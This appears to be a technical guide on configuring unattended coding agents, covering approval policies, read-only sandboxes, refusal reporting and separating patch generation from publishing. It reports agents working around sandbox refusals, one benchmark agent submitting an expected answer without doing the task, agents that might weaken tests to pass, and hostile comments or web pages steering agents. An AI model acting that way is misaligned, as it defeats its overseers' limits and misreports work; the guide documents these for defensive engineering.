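The team can install a missing library before the nightly job starts, but it can't foresee everything the agent will need. Eventually a command will require something the sandbox doesn't allow when nobody is awake to approve it. The harness can then refuse the request, wait for an answer or allow the action anyway.

### Refuse, wait or allow

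If the harness refuses an action, it tells the model that the action didn't happen, and the run continues. The team loses only the work that depended on that action. For example, an agent that can't install a library can skip the tests that need it and still report the bugs it finds by reading the code.

An agent that waits for approval does nothing until a person decides, so in an unattended run the team often gets no report at all. The request holds up the job until the build server's time limit stops it, and the bugs the agent had already found may never reach anyone. Waiting makes more sense when someone will be back within the hour.

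When nobody answers an approval request, a harness can wait indefinitely, refuse the request after a time limit, or wait and send one reminder. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) catalogues these options, drawing on Joshi's experience of building one harness and trying ten others. Joshi observed how five of those ten handle approval requests, and four of the five wait indefinitely. The paper doesn't record their versions, so this is only a rough guide to current products.

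Allowing the action gets the most work done, but it defeats the purpose of requiring approval, because the action goes beyond what the user has permitted. In Joshi's example, a scheduled task reads a web page containing hostile instructions and then follows them with full access to the shell and the network.

### What each agent does

Codex refuses all approval requests under `never`, and under `granular` it refuses only the categories that the user has switched off. OpenAI lists five categories: requests to leave the sandbox, prompts from command rules, MCP prompts, requests for extra permissions and approvals for skill scripts. `granular` suits a developer who wants to see only some requests, but in an unattended run nobody will answer requests in the categories left on, so `never` is simpler. Codex also refuses when a reviewer agent fails to run or gives an answer that Codex can't read.

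The `-p` option runs Claude Code without its terminal interface. Since version 2.1.302, such a run starts in Manual mode by default, and Anthropic states that Claude Code then denies any call that needs approval and has not been approved in advance. Earlier versions could start in auto mode in some cases, such as when the user had turned telemetry off. A team that wants the same behaviour on every machine should therefore set the mode explicitly.

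A `-p` run can also have a permission host, a program that answers approval requests for the user or passes them to a person. Claude Code waits for the host's answer unless the option `--permission-prompts none` makes it refuse the request. According to Anthropic, Claude Code then tells the model that nobody can approve the request and that it shouldn't try again.

In `dontAsk` mode, Claude Code denies every call that would otherwise prompt for approval, without consulting the host. In `bypassPermissions` mode, it approves nearly everything, including calls to tools that aren't on the user's allowed list. Anthropic warns that listing only the Read tool as allowed doesn't restrict the agent in this mode, because Claude Code still approves shell commands and edits.

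| Agent and setting | What happens to a request nobody can answer |
|---|---|
| Codex with `never` | Refused |
| Codex with `granular` | Refused in the categories switched off; the others still ask |
| Claude Code with `-p` and no permission host | Refused |
| Claude Code with `-p` and a permission host | Waits, unless the user sets `--permission-prompts none` |
| Claude Code in `dontAsk` mode | Refused |
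| Claude Code in `bypassPermissions` mode | Allowed, with a few exceptions |
| OpenCode | Depends on the program that runs it |

Codex and Claude Code also differ in how often they have to refuse a command. Codex starts `pytest` in its read-only sandbox without approval. In Manual mode, Claude Code runs a built-in set of read-only commands without approval, but `pytest` needs approval, so the nightly job would run no tests unless the team had allowed `pytest` beforehand.

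OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, has rules that give each action one of three effects: `allow`, `deny` or `ask`. According to its documentation, `ask` waits for a decision from the client, the program through which the user runs the agent, and each non-interactive client must provide its own way of handling these requests. They rarely arise with the default settings, because the base policy allows everything except reading certain `.env` files, but they matter to users who have written stricter rules.

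At one point, `opencode run` automatically rejected every `ask` request, according to a code change proposed by the contributor radical-beard. Users complained that the agent would start, run `ls` and exit without doing anything useful. The proposed change would approve each request once by default, with a `--no-auto-approve` option for teams that wanted the old behaviour in their automatic checks. `deny` rules would still apply.

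The complaint is reasonable, since an agent that can only list files isn't useful, but the proposed remedy turns "ask" into "allow". A developer might mark all shell commands as `ask` to review each one, and forbid only `git push`. In a scheduled job, the proposal would let the agent run any shell command except `git push` without review. A team using OpenCode should check what its version does by marking a harmless command as `ask` and running it unattended.

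In an interactive session, Claude Code prompts the user to trust a new folder before it runs the folder's hooks or connects to its MCP servers. A `-p` run skips this prompt and does both, even in a folder the user has never trusted. The `--bare` option prevents this by not loading the hooks or servers. For a nightly job that reads code from many contributors, this matters more than most of the settings above, because hooks run outside the sandbox.

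### Runs that only look attended

A harness can't refuse a request on the grounds that nobody is there to approve it if it classifies the run as attended. Joshi calls a stretch of work "watched" when a person is available to answer questions, and describes several ways a harness can misclassify it.

The simplest way for a run to become unattended is for the person to leave. A developer might start the bug search by hand at six in the evening, watch it for ten minutes and go home. If the session needs approval at seven, it waits all night. If the developer put it in a permissive mode, intending to watch it, it continues with the same permissions and no supervision.

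A harness can also treat its own messages as the user's. For example, a session might reach its usage limit at 8 p.m., and the harness might automatically send a message to continue when the limit resets at 1 a.m. If the harness records a person's presence once for the whole conversation, the work that follows counts as attended. Reports from background checks and messages from other agents cause the same problem. A scheduled prompt can also contain a settings command that adds an allow rule, which would give later runs a permission that no person chose.

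Joshi recommends deciding for each piece of work whether it counts as watched, based on the message that started it. It should count only if the harness knows that a person typed that message. Otherwise, any action that needs approval should be refused immediately. The recommendation comes from reasoning that Joshi only partly tested, and the examples come largely from one harness. Still, it explains why Anthropic says that `--permission-prompts none` matters most when a run has a permission host. Claude Code can send requests to the running host, but the person who would answer them may be asleep.

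The drawback of marking work this way is that an overnight job started in a permissive mode would lose some of its permissions when it resumed after a usage limit, and might then reject commands it had been running all evening. A team can avoid this by treating any job that will outlast the working day as unattended from the start.

### How often a job reaches the boundary

Refusing matters little if jobs seldom need anything beyond the sandbox. In OpenAI's snapshot of agents that could write in their workspace, 7.2% of actions reached the boundary. If each action has the same chance q of reaching it, independently of the others, a job of n actions avoids the boundary with probability:

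(1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 0.072, a job of 10 actions has a 47% chance of never reaching the boundary, and a job of 50 actions has a 2.4% chance. On these assumptions, almost every long job would have at least one action refused, and a job of 50 actions would have between three and four refused on average.

Actions in the same job are not independent, though, because they share a purpose. A job that needs one package from the internet probably needs several, while a job that only reads source files may need none. Suppose one job in five tries to cross the boundary with 36% of its actions, and the other four never do. The average is still 7.2%, but 80% of jobs meet no refusals, however long they are. For the same average rate, differences between jobs always raise the share that meet no refusals and concentrate the refusals in the rest.

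A refusal also changes what the agent does next. It may retry the same action, or give up on that part of the task and never need to cross the sandbox boundary again. OpenAI's figure comes from runs in which a reviewer agent approved nearly every request, so it shows little about how agents behave after a refusal.

The figure also doesn't apply to a read-only sandbox, where every edit to the project would count as reaching the boundary too. An agent that has to fix a bug can't avoid the boundary, because the task requires at least one write. The nightly job only has to find bugs, so its refusals should come mostly from tests that write temporary files. A few trial runs would give the team a better estimate of the number of refusals than OpenAI's average.

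### What refusals do to an agent's work

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It introduces a test called Boundary-Bench, in which 12 models attempted 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming and system administration problems that an agent solves through a terminal. Each model tried each task three times at each of three levels of restriction. OpenAI's models ran in Codex and Anthropic's in Claude Code.

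At the first level the agent had administrator rights, an open network and a writable disk. The second level removed the administrator rights. The strictest level also limited network connections to 205 addresses that developers commonly use, and limited writing to the agent's working directories, temporary directories and a few places that the harness needs. The operating system enforced these limits, and checks before each run confirmed that they worked. Nobody told the agents about the limits, so they found out from ordinary error messages.

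At the strictest level, success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points across all 12 models, and the cost of running them rose by 16.0% to 167.3%. The table shows five of the models.

| Model and harness | Success with no restrictions | Success at the strictest level | Increase in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 83.9% | 74.2% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Codex | 71.9% | 53.9% | 16% |
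| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 77.5% | 65.2% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 73.4% | 55.1% | 21% |
| Grok 4.5, Grok Build | 82.0% | 74.9% | 167% |

Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, but its cost rose by far the most. GPT-5.6 Luna showed nearly the opposite pattern. With only three attempts per task, the order of the models isn't reliable, and the researchers don't present it as a ranking.

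Some of the loss was unavoidable. Davidovich and colleagues checked whether each task could still be solved under the strictest limits and found solutions for 82, including 32 for which they wrote a new solution themselves. The other seven tasks required something the limits forbade, such as installing a program in a read-only system directory. On the 82 solvable tasks, success fell by 2.4 to 13.5 points.

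Most of that loss appeared as soon as the agents lost their administrator rights. Average success across all the models on the solvable tasks fell from 72.5% to 66.9% at the second level, which removed those rights, and to 65.1% at the strictest, which also limited access to files and network addresses. A team whose agent already runs under an ordinary user account has therefore already taken much of this loss without noticing.

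#### How the extra failures ended

Blocked agents hardly ever gave up early and reported the problem. The share of runs on the solvable tasks that stopped early was 2.4% without restrictions and 2.7% at the strictest level. The share that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4%, and the share that finished in time with a wrong solution rose from 12.8% to 15.5%. Timeouts made up about 59% of the additional failures, and wrong solutions about 37%.

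Almost all of Codex's additional failures were wrong solutions delivered in time. After a nightly job, these are harder to notice than timeouts because a wrong result can look like any other report.

When an action was refused, the agents mostly looked for another way to do the task. Davidovich and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex 100 times per condition on each of two tasks, and read all 200 restricted runs. The typical run cost about three times as much with the restrictions as without them. The researchers attributed this almost entirely to workarounds, in which the agent built its tools from source code or substituted other data for what it couldn't download. The success rate stayed at 84% on one task but fell from 90% to 29% on the other, where failed runs cost about as much as successful ones.

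Workarounds were legitimate in this test because the agents had no instructions against them. In a real job, a refusal may reflect a decision the team wants the agent to respect, and an agent this persistent could spend the night trying to get around it.

#### Which refusals led to retries

The refusals were concentrated in a minority of runs. At the strictest level, Davidovich and colleagues had complete records for 2,051 runs, which contained 5,800 blocked actions, or an average of 2.8 per run. If these had fallen at random, about 94% of runs would have had at least one, but only 33% did. The calculation that assumes independent actions leaves out this clustering.

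Network refusals made up nine-tenths of the total. Runs with at least one network refusal averaged 10.5, and one run had 171. About 62% of these refusals were repeat attempts to reach an address that had already failed in the same run, but software such as package installers retries automatically, and the records don't distinguish those retries from the agent's own. Each run with a blocked write had only one, and none of these writes was retried. Both programs and models evidently stop trying after a "Read-only file system" error, which is encouraging for read-only runs.

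Davidovich and colleagues also found that the strictest limits reduced success much more on tasks whose original reference solution no longer worked. Success fell from 70.3% to 54.5% on the 32 tasks that needed a new solution, but barely changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%, on the 50 whose original solution still worked. This is another reason to run the test suite in the sandbox without a model before the first nightly job.

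The agents could always write in a workspace, so the test doesn't measure a fully read-only run. Most of the tasks ask for a file of some kind, so nearly all of them would be impossible in Codex's read-only sandbox. The strictest level tested is closer to a workspace-write sandbox with approvals off, but Codex also blocks network access by default, while these agents could still reach 205 addresses. The original solutions to 36 of the 89 tasks download something, so Codex's default settings could lower the success rate more than the test shows. A team should be able to limit the drop by telling its agent in advance what the sandbox forbids and installing what the task needs.

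### Choosing between four set-ups

A team that runs Codex unattended has four realistic choices.

| Set-up | When the agent needs more than it has | What a wrong command could damage | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only with `never` | The action fails and the run continues | No files | Bug searches, reviews and questions about the code |
| Workspace-write with `never` | The action fails and the run continues | The project, except protected parts such as `.git`, and temporary files | Fixes and builds whose dependencies are already installed |
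| Workspace-write with prompts | The run stops or waits for a person | The same, and whatever the person approves | Work that someone looks in on |
| Full access in a disposable container | Codex refuses nothing, so only the container's limits apply | Everything in the container, and whatever its network and credentials can reach | Work that must install software, in a trusted repository |

Workspace-write with prompts is the usual choice when someone is present, but it is the worst of the four configurations for an unattended run. It carries the same risk as workspace-write with `never`, and the run may also produce nothing because no one is there to approve its requests.

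Because the team deletes the container after the run, an agent can install packages and change system files inside it without much consequence. But deleting the container can't undo what the agent did through the network or an attached service, such as sending a password to a stranger or emptying a database with a login key. The container should therefore hold no credentials whose leak or misuse would matter to the team.

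The choice comes down to comparing the cost of a wrong change with the cost of an unfinished job. Let u be the share of runs that refusals leave unfinished and U the cost of one such run. Let h be the share of runs in which allowing every request would lead to a harmful change, and H the cost of that change. Refusing is cheaper when:

u × U < h × H

If u is 18%, close to the largest loss in Boundary-Bench, and a developer loses half an hour in the morning to each unfinished job, refusals waste an average of about five and a half minutes per run. If a harmful change takes 20 hours to repair, refusing saves time overall as long as allowing everything would cause such a change more than once in about 220 runs, or between one and two times a year for a nightly job. The half hour and the 20 hours are invented, and nobody has published a good estimate of h. But the nightly job should have a much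 lower u than 18% because it doesn't have to write anything, so even one accident every few years would justify refusing.

If the job has to repair a broken release before customers arrive at eight, though, an unfinished run might be worse than a damaged workspace that Git can restore. That supports using a workspace-write sandbox or a container for that job, but it does little to justify allowing every request on a developer's own laptop, where H has no obvious upper limit.

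The formula also holds only if the team can tell when a job is unfinished. If the agent reports no bugs because half the tests never ran, and the team believes it, the loss from that run is the damage done by any bug that reaches customers, rather than half an hour.

### How a run should report refusals

An empty list of bugs can mean the agent checked everything and found nothing, or that it couldn't check. The agent has to report which is the case, and it can only do so if it understood what happened during the run.

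Joshi recommends telling the model who or what refused the action, such as a person, a rule or the absence of anyone to ask, and that the action was not performed. A message of only "denied" can lead the model to try again or look for a workaround, though Joshi leaves open whether better wording prevents this. Claude Code's refusal message with `--permission-prompts none` is similar to what Joshi recommends. When the kernel blocks a write, the model gets only the usual system error, so the team should explain in the prompt that the run is read-only and that such errors come from the sandbox.

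The final report can then have a required place for unfinished work. In Codex the team can do this with an output schema, saved as `report-schema.json`:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "status": { "type": "string", "enum": ["complete", "partial"] },
    "bugs": { "type": "array", "items": { "type": "string" } },
    "checks_not_completed": { "type": "array", "items": { "type": "string" } }
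  },
  "required": ["status", "bugs", "checks_not_completed"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

With the `nightly-review` profile supplying the file permissions, the command becomes:

```
codex exec --ignore-rules -c approval_policy=never \
  --json --output-schema report-schema.json -o report.json \
  "Find likely bugs. List every check you could not complete, and why." \
  > events.jsonl
```

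A required field makes it harder for the agent to forget the subject, but the agent still fills it in, and its answer is worth checking because it can look complete when the work hasn't been done. One Boundary-Bench task asks the agent to download a dataset and count its tokens, and the strictest limits block the download. In 13 runs the agent still submitted the exact expected number and passed. The record of at least one of those runs contains no successful download and no counting. The model may have remembered the answer from its training data.

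The general rule in the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* is to trust observed evidence over the agent's closing statement. For refusals, that evidence is the harness's own record. Claude Code lists refused calls under `permission_denials` in the final message of its JSON event stream. Codex can send each approval decision to a telemetry service, noting whether the configuration or a user made it. The events saved in `events.jsonl` also show which commands the agent ran, so that file needs the same protection as the other logs.

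These records probably miss writes that the sandbox blocked inside a permitted command such as `pytest`, because the harness itself refused nothing. Only the command's output can show them. A script can search the saved output for phrases such as "Read-only file system", but a program may hide the error or describe it differently. Checking that the expected work was done is more reliable. If the suite normally runs 400 tests and the output accounts for 310, the result is partial, even if the agent marked it complete in the status field.

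The exit code, the number a program returns when it ends, is also a poor guide. Claude Code returns zero for success and another number when the run fails, but a refusal doesn't end the run, so a job can presumably have several refusals and still return zero. The script that starts the job should set its own status and mark the report as partial if the agent lists an unfinished check, the harness records a refusal, or the number of tests is too low.

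A run can also produce a partial result without any refusal. Joshi found that the harness in the study stored a reply as complete when the connection had closed before the model finished, and argues that every run should end with exactly one recorded reason. If a `claude -p` run reaches the build server's time limit and the server stops it with the usual termination signal, Claude Code exits with code 143 and records no result for the unfinished work. A run can also start without one of its tools. According to OpenAI, Codex normally continues without an MCP server that fails to start, but `codex exec` stops with an error if the team has marked that server as `required = true`. Claude Code skips a server whose configuration is invalid and still exits cleanly, so the script has to check for `mcp_server_errors` at the start of the event stream.

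A clear record of refusals also lets the team make a decision after the run. A developer who finds in the morning that 90 tests needed a missing library can install it and continue the same session with `codex exec resume`, asking only for the tests that didn't run. This needs a saved session, so the team would have to leave out `--ephemeral` and protect the session files instead.

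## Which jobs can be done read-only, and how does the result become a change?

The nightly bug search works in a read-only sandbox because it only has to produce text, which the harness delivers from outside the sandbox. Many other jobs are similar. Some jobs have to change files to produce anything useful, but the team can still stop the agent from publishing those changes itself.

### Sorting jobs by what they must write

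| Job | What the agent has to write | What the team receives |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about the code | Nothing | An answer |
| Reviewing a proposed change | Nothing | Comments |
| Sorting bug reports | Nothing | A list in order of urgency |
| Planning a change | Nothing | A plan |
| Drafting release notes | Nothing | A draft |
| Running the test suite | Usually temporary files, sometimes build output | Test results |
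| Fixing code | Source files | A patch |
| Updating dependencies | Installed packages and the project's list of versions | A patch |

A patch is a file that lists changes line by line, so that another program can apply them.

An agent can draft release notes from the repository's own history, but bug reports and build logs are usually on a server that sandboxed commands can't reach. A script can fetch them first and pass them to the agent. This command, adapted from one of OpenAI's examples, does so with the log of a failed build:

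```
gh run view 5821 --log \
  | codex exec "Explain in one paragraph why this build failed." \
  | gh pr comment 412 --body-file -
```

`gh` is GitHub's command-line tool. The first command downloads the log, the agent writes the explanation, and the last command posts it as a comment. The agent itself needs no network access and writes no files.

OpenAI also pipes the output of `npm test` into Codex in this way. The tests run outside the agent's sandbox, so they can write whatever they need. The agent only reads the results, so it can't rerun a single test or try a smaller case. The tests also run with the user account's full permissions, so this works better on a build server that already runs them on every change than on a developer's laptop.

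Updating dependencies requires network access as well as write access. In Codex cloud, OpenAI's hosted version, a set-up phase can download the packages the team specified, and the agent then works offline by default. OpenAI makes secrets available during set-up and removes them before the agent starts.

### OpenAI's example for fixing failed builds

When a job has to change code, the team can split it into two stages. First, an agent without permission to publish produces a patch. Then a short script with that permission applies the patch. If the agent follows a hostile comment, it still can't publish anything, and the script can't follow the comment because it doesn't use a model.

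OpenAI's example uses GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs. Each job can have its own permissions and secrets, and jobs on GitHub's own machines each start on a fresh virtual machine. GitHub also supplies a short-lived token, `GITHUB_TOKEN`, for acting on the repository. The *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, lists the compromise of a token with write permission among the main dangers of letting an attacker's code run in a workflow.

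| | `generate_fix` | `open_pr` |
|---|---|---|
| Starts when | The project's usual checks fail | The first job has produced a patch |
| Repository permissions | Read the contents | Write the contents and pull requests |
| OpenAI API key | Yes, through a proxy | No |
| Runs a model | Yes | No |
| Runs the project's code | Yes | No |
| Result | `codex.patch` | A pull request |

The `generate_fix` job downloads the commit that failed, installs the dependencies and starts Codex. Codex is prompted to reproduce the failure, make the smallest change that lets the tests pass and run them again. A script then saves the difference from the original commit as a patch. The `open_pr` job downloads the commit again, applies the patch, pushes the result to a new branch and opens a pull request with a note requesting review.

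In an older version from about May 2026, OpenAI gave one job both the API key and write permission. That job also ran the project's installation scripts and tests, so a malicious package could have stolen the key or changed the repository.

The older version had one advantage. Its workflow ran the tests itself after Codex finished and opened a pull request only if they passed. The current workflow tells the agent to run the tests but doesn't run them itself, so a patch that fixes nothing can still become a pull request. A team could add a third job between the other two that applies the patch and runs the tests, with a read-only token and no API key. The tests shouldn't run in `open_pr`, where the patched code would have access to a job that can write to the repository.

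The example also leaves the sandbox setting to the action's default. Plain `codex exec` defaults to read-only, so a team that copies the example should set `sandbox: workspace-write` explicitly. In public projects, this type of workflow can also start after a check fails on a stranger's proposed change and then run the stranger's code. These projects should run the workflow only if the failed commit came from their own repository.

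### Two meanings of "read-only"

The `generate_fix` job is read-only in the sense that its repository token can't change anything on GitHub. The agent can still edit any source file in its checkout, the copy of the repository on the job's machine, and it needs to edit files there to make the patch.

A read-only sandbox doesn't limit what a token permits, so an agent with network access and a write token could still delete a branch on GitHub. The nightly job should have both a read-only sandbox and a read-only token. A job that fixes code has to edit files, so only its token can be read-only.

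OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* has a separate setting, `safety-strategy`, that can also be set to `read-only`. This option prevents Codex from changing files or using the network, but Codex still runs with elevated privileges, and OpenAI warns against relying on it alone to protect secrets. The default, `drop-sudo`, removes administrator rights for the rest of the job.

The same page has a code-review example that gives the agent's job a workspace-write sandbox and permission to write to pull requests, though a review needs neither. OpenAI's security-review example is a better one to copy, because the review job can only read the repository and a separate job without the API key posts the comment.

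### The complete nightly configuration

The nightly job should have its own Codex directory, so that a developer's personal settings, saved rules and MCP servers don't affect it. This is the `config.toml` file for that directory:

```toml
default_permissions = "nightly-review"
web_search = "disabled"

[shell_environment_policy]
include_only = ["PATH", "HOME"]

[permissions.nightly-review.filesystem]
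":minimal" = "read"
"/tmp" = "write"
glob_scan_max_depth = 4

[permissions.nightly-review.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"." = "read"
"**/*.env" = "deny"
```

The profile lets tests write temporary files but keeps the project read-only. It uses `/tmp` because OpenAI's list of supported paths includes absolute paths but not the `:slash_tmp` name used in the earlier example. A team that wants no writes can delete the `/tmp` line, but some tests will then fail.

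The scheduled script is:

```bash
#!/bin/bash
set -eu
umask 027
export CODEX_HOME=/srv/nightly/codex-home
out=/srv/nightly/reports/$(date +%F)
mkdir -p "$out"

codex exec --strict-config --ignore-rules \
  -c approval_policy=never \
  --cd /srv/nightly/repo \
  --output-schema /srv/nightly/report-schema.json \
  --json -o "$out/report.json" \
  "Find likely bugs, with file and line. The project is read-only.
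   List blocked writes as unfinished checks, not as bugs." \
  < /dev/null > "$out/events.jsonl"
```

According to OpenAI's *Command line options*, Codex reads a `-c` value as JSON if it can and as plain text otherwise, so `never` needs no quotation marks. The schema is the one from the previous section, which requires a list of unfinished checks. The input is empty (`/dev/null`) because Codex treats anything piped to it as extra context for the prompt.

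According to OpenAI, `--strict-config` makes Codex stop if the configuration file contains a field that the installed version doesn't recognise. This is useful because permission profiles were still in beta in the June 2026 documentation. The team can also install a specific version of Codex so that an update doesn't change how the job runs.

The script leaves out `--trust`, which is safer for a job that reads code from many contributors. Since version 0.169.0, `codex exec` has ignored a project's own configuration and MCP servers in a directory the user hasn't trusted, unless the user adds that option, according to *Codex CLI Guide 2026* (2026), an independent guide.

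If `sandbox_mode` appears in any active configuration file, including one for the whole machine, Codex ignores the profile without warning and uses the older sandbox settings. Testing the profile with `codex sandbox` won't reveal this, because that command selects the profile by name. The team should therefore do a trial run in which the prompt tells the agent to print a harmless decoy file outside the project, and check that the read fails.

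Codex writes the final message to `report.json` and the event log to `events.jsonl`. Both are outside the repository, so the next night's agent won't read them as part of the project. A second script can then publish the report:

```bash
out=/srv/nightly/reports/$(date +%F)
jq -r '"Status: " + .status,
  (.bugs[] | "- " + .),
  (.checks_not_completed[] | "- Not checked: " + .)' \
  "$out/report.json" > /srv/publisher/body.md
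gh issue create --repo example/calendar \
  --title "Nightly bug report" --body-file /srv/publisher/body.md
```

`jq` extracts fields from JSON, and an issue is an entry in a project's list of bugs and tasks. The second script should run under a separate account that holds the GitHub login and belongs to the group that can read the reports, so the account that runs the agent never needs that login.

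### GitHub's safe outputs

GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system for running agents such as Codex and Claude in GitHub Actions, has this separation built in. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* describes how the agent gets read-only repository permissions and submits structured requests, which separate jobs with write permission carry out. For the nightly report, the relevant settings would be:

```yaml
permissions:
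  contents: read
safe-outputs:
  create-issue:
    title-prefix: "[nightly bugs] "
    close-older-issues: true
```

With the last setting, GitHub closes up to ten of the workflow's earlier reports when it creates a new one. By default, each run can create at most one issue, one comment and one pull request. Agents can also report missing tools or data without limit, which helps with the problem of unfinished checks.

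GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a system that holds the agent's requests until the agent has exited. Before any request becomes a change, fixed checks discard operations that the team hasn't allowed, limit the number of operations, and remove secrets and unwanted content such as web addresses.

GitHub claims that even a fully compromised agent can't directly modify the repository. This is a strong guarantee about permissions, but it doesn't ensure that the agent's proposals are good. A compromised agent can still submit one harmful pull request that looks plausible, and a person might merge it.

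### From a bug report to a fix

If the nightly report identifies a real leap-year bug, the team can get a fix from the agent in three ways.

| Method | Can the agent test the fix? | What the person approves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch in the final message | No | The exact change | The patch may not apply or work |
| Edits in a disposable copy | Yes | The exact change | The agent needs a writable environment |
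| Plan first, then write access | Yes, in the second stage | A description of the change | The agent may depart from the plan |

The first method works in a strict read-only sandbox. The agent includes a patch in its report, and a script can run `git apply --check` to test whether the patch fits the current code, without changing any files. Models can get line numbers or surrounding text wrong, so this method is best for changes of a few lines.

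A disposable copy is better for most fixes, because the agent can edit, run the tests and correct its own mistakes. The build-fixing example and Codex cloud both work this way. In Codex cloud, `codex apply` copies a finished task's changes into the developer's files. GitHub gives the agent read-only access to the machine's whole file system, then places empty temporary layers over selected directories, so the agent can use the installed compilers but cannot alter them.

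Planning first helps when there are several reasonable fixes, since a developer can reject a poor approach before the agent spends an hour on it. GitHub's *Security Best Practices* recommends an approval step between making a plan and applying it. Infrastructure tools such as Terraform already support this and can carry out exactly the plan a person approved. An agent's plan is less binding because it is ordinary text, and the model may interpret it differently once it starts editing, so the developer still has to read the patch.

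In Codex, the developer can continue the night's session with `codex exec resume`. Since version 0.172.0, according to the *Codex CLI Guide 2026*, this restores the session's saved sandbox permissions unless the user overrides them, so the resumed agent still can't edit the project. The team can add a second profile to the configuration file:

```toml
[permissions.nightly-fix]
extends = "nightly-review"

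[permissions.nightly-fix.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"." = "write"
".git" = "read"
".codex" = "read"
```

The developer could then run:

```
codex exec -c default_permissions=nightly-fix -c approval_policy=never \
  resume SESSION_ID "Carry out step 1 of the plan and run the tests."
```

OpenAI lists no sandbox option for `resume` itself, so the team should test this override before relying on it. Using `--sandbox workspace-write` instead would switch off the profile and its limits on reading. Giving the session's identifier is also safer than using `--last`, which selects the most recent session from the current directory and might pick a different job.

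Resuming the session saves the agent from reading the code again, but keeps everything from the overnight run in the conversation. If a hostile comment influenced the agent during that run, it could still do so after the developer approves the plan. Starting a new session with only the approved plan removes the old text, although the agent may read the same comment again in the repository.

### Why the publishing step can't trust its input

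An agent may follow instructions in a hostile comment, so its message or patch can contain text chosen by an attacker. The second stage has write permission, so handling that text carelessly would defeat the purpose of separating the stages.

The easiest mistake is to let the agent's message become part of a shell command. GitHub Actions can insert a value into a script before the shell runs it. If a job inserted the message this way and it contained a command inside `$(...)`, the shell would run that command with the job's write access to the repository. OpenAI's examples put the message in an environment variable, which the posting script reads as data. The nightly publishing script avoids the problem with `--body-file`. An output schema doesn't prevent this, because a valid text field can still contain a command.

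A patch needs different checks because it can change files that other programs run automatically, such as workflow definitions, installation scripts and test settings. The publishing job can list the affected files with `git apply --numstat` and reject a patch that touches anything outside the directories the team expects. A reviewer who runs the branch's tests on a laptop would also run the agent's code outside any sandbox, so it is better to leave the tests to the separate test job.

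The next reader of the nightly report may be another agent. GitHub lets a workflow create an issue and assign it to GitHub's Copilot agent, which might then write code based on the issue. A hostile instruction in the report could reach an agent with more permissions than the one that wrote the report. For this job, a person should decide which reports to forward to another agent.

### How much work is left for people

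Automatic checks can limit which files a patch changes, but they can't establish that a new leap-year rule is correct, so a developer has to read the change and decide whether it solves the problem. They should look especially closely at edits to the tests, since an agent told to make the tests pass could do so by weakening them.

The reviewer makes one decision at the end instead of many during the run, and can see the whole change. That should help with the missing context that led people to approve harmful actions in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, but a tired developer can still merge a patch without reading it.

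False alarms can make up most of the work. If a developer needs m minutes to check each reported bug and a share g of the reports are real, the time spent per real bug is:

m / g

If a report takes 10 minutes to check and one report in four is real, a team spends 40 minutes checking reports for every real bug it finds. Both starting numbers are invented, but a team can replace them with its own after a few weeks of recording how long checks take and which reports lead to a fix. If checking takes too long, the team can ask the agent to report only bugs it can demonstrate with a failing test. Limits like GitHub's also keep one night of bad reports from filling the issue list.

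Opening a pull request doesn't guarantee a review. The `contents: write` permission in `open_pr` also allows pushes to existing branches, including the main branch, unless the team has protected them. The team should set GitHub to require a person's approval before any change reaches the main branch.

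## How far can the boundary itself be trusted?

Branch protection works because GitHub enforces it on its own server, where the agent can't interfere. The read-only sandbox instead runs on the same machine as the agent's commands. Its guarantee that no command changes a file, writes(P) = ∅, assumes that four things work.

| Part | What it has to do | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Refuse every forbidden write | A bug gives a command rights it shouldn't have |
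| Sandbox program | Set up the limits before the command starts | A container blocks the features that bubblewrap needs |
| Harness | Choose the right limits and start every command inside them | It picks the wrong directory as the writable one |
| Configuration | State what the team intended | An old `sandbox_mode` setting switches the profile off |

The harness failure in the table happened in Codex versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0. According to OSV's public vulnerability record *CVE-2025-59532* (2025), Codex could let commands write to a working directory chosen by the model, even if it was outside the folder where the user had started the session. The kernel worked correctly but was enforcing the wrong boundary. GitLab's advisory database records the fix in version 0.39.0, which bases the boundary on where the user started the session. The bug should not have affected a read-only sandbox, which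 has no writable directory.

Other harness bugs could affect a read-only run. Codex version 0.170.0, released on November 18, 2026, fixed a bug that removed sandbox restrictions from child threads (conversations started from an existing one), according to Releasebot. Codex also changes quickly, having been at version 0.149.0 just 90 days earlier, on August 20. Staying on one version avoids new bugs but leaves existing ones unfixed, so a team that does this should watch the release notes for sandbox fixes and retest the sandbox after each upgrade.

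### What runs outside the sandbox

In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of complete mediation, which requires a system to check every access to every object. An attacker can use any access that goes unchecked. They also warned against reusing the result of an earlier check, since permissions may have changed. A 1972 report by James Anderson for the US Air Force had described a component that makes such checks, called a reference monitor. It should be impossible to bypass or tamper with, and small enough to verify.

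The kernel comes close to complete mediation for commands, but a run includes more than commands. Let T be the harness with its built-in tools, and E the other programs it starts, such as MCP servers and hooks. Then:

writes(run) = writes(P) ∪ writes(T) ∪ writes(E)

The read-only sandbox guarantees only that the first of these sets is empty.

In Claude Code, built-in tools such as Read and Edit are the smaller gap in the boundary. Anthropic points out that they don't start arbitrary programs. A request to edit a file has one predictable effect, so it is much easier to check in advance than a `pytest` command. The bigger gap includes MCP servers, hooks and plugin monitors (background processes that a plugin can add).

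Codex's sandbox doesn't cover MCP servers either. Codex's harness also writes files itself, including the nightly job's `report.json`. That is acceptable because the team's script, not the model, chooses the path. If the job has no MCP servers or hooks, E is empty too.

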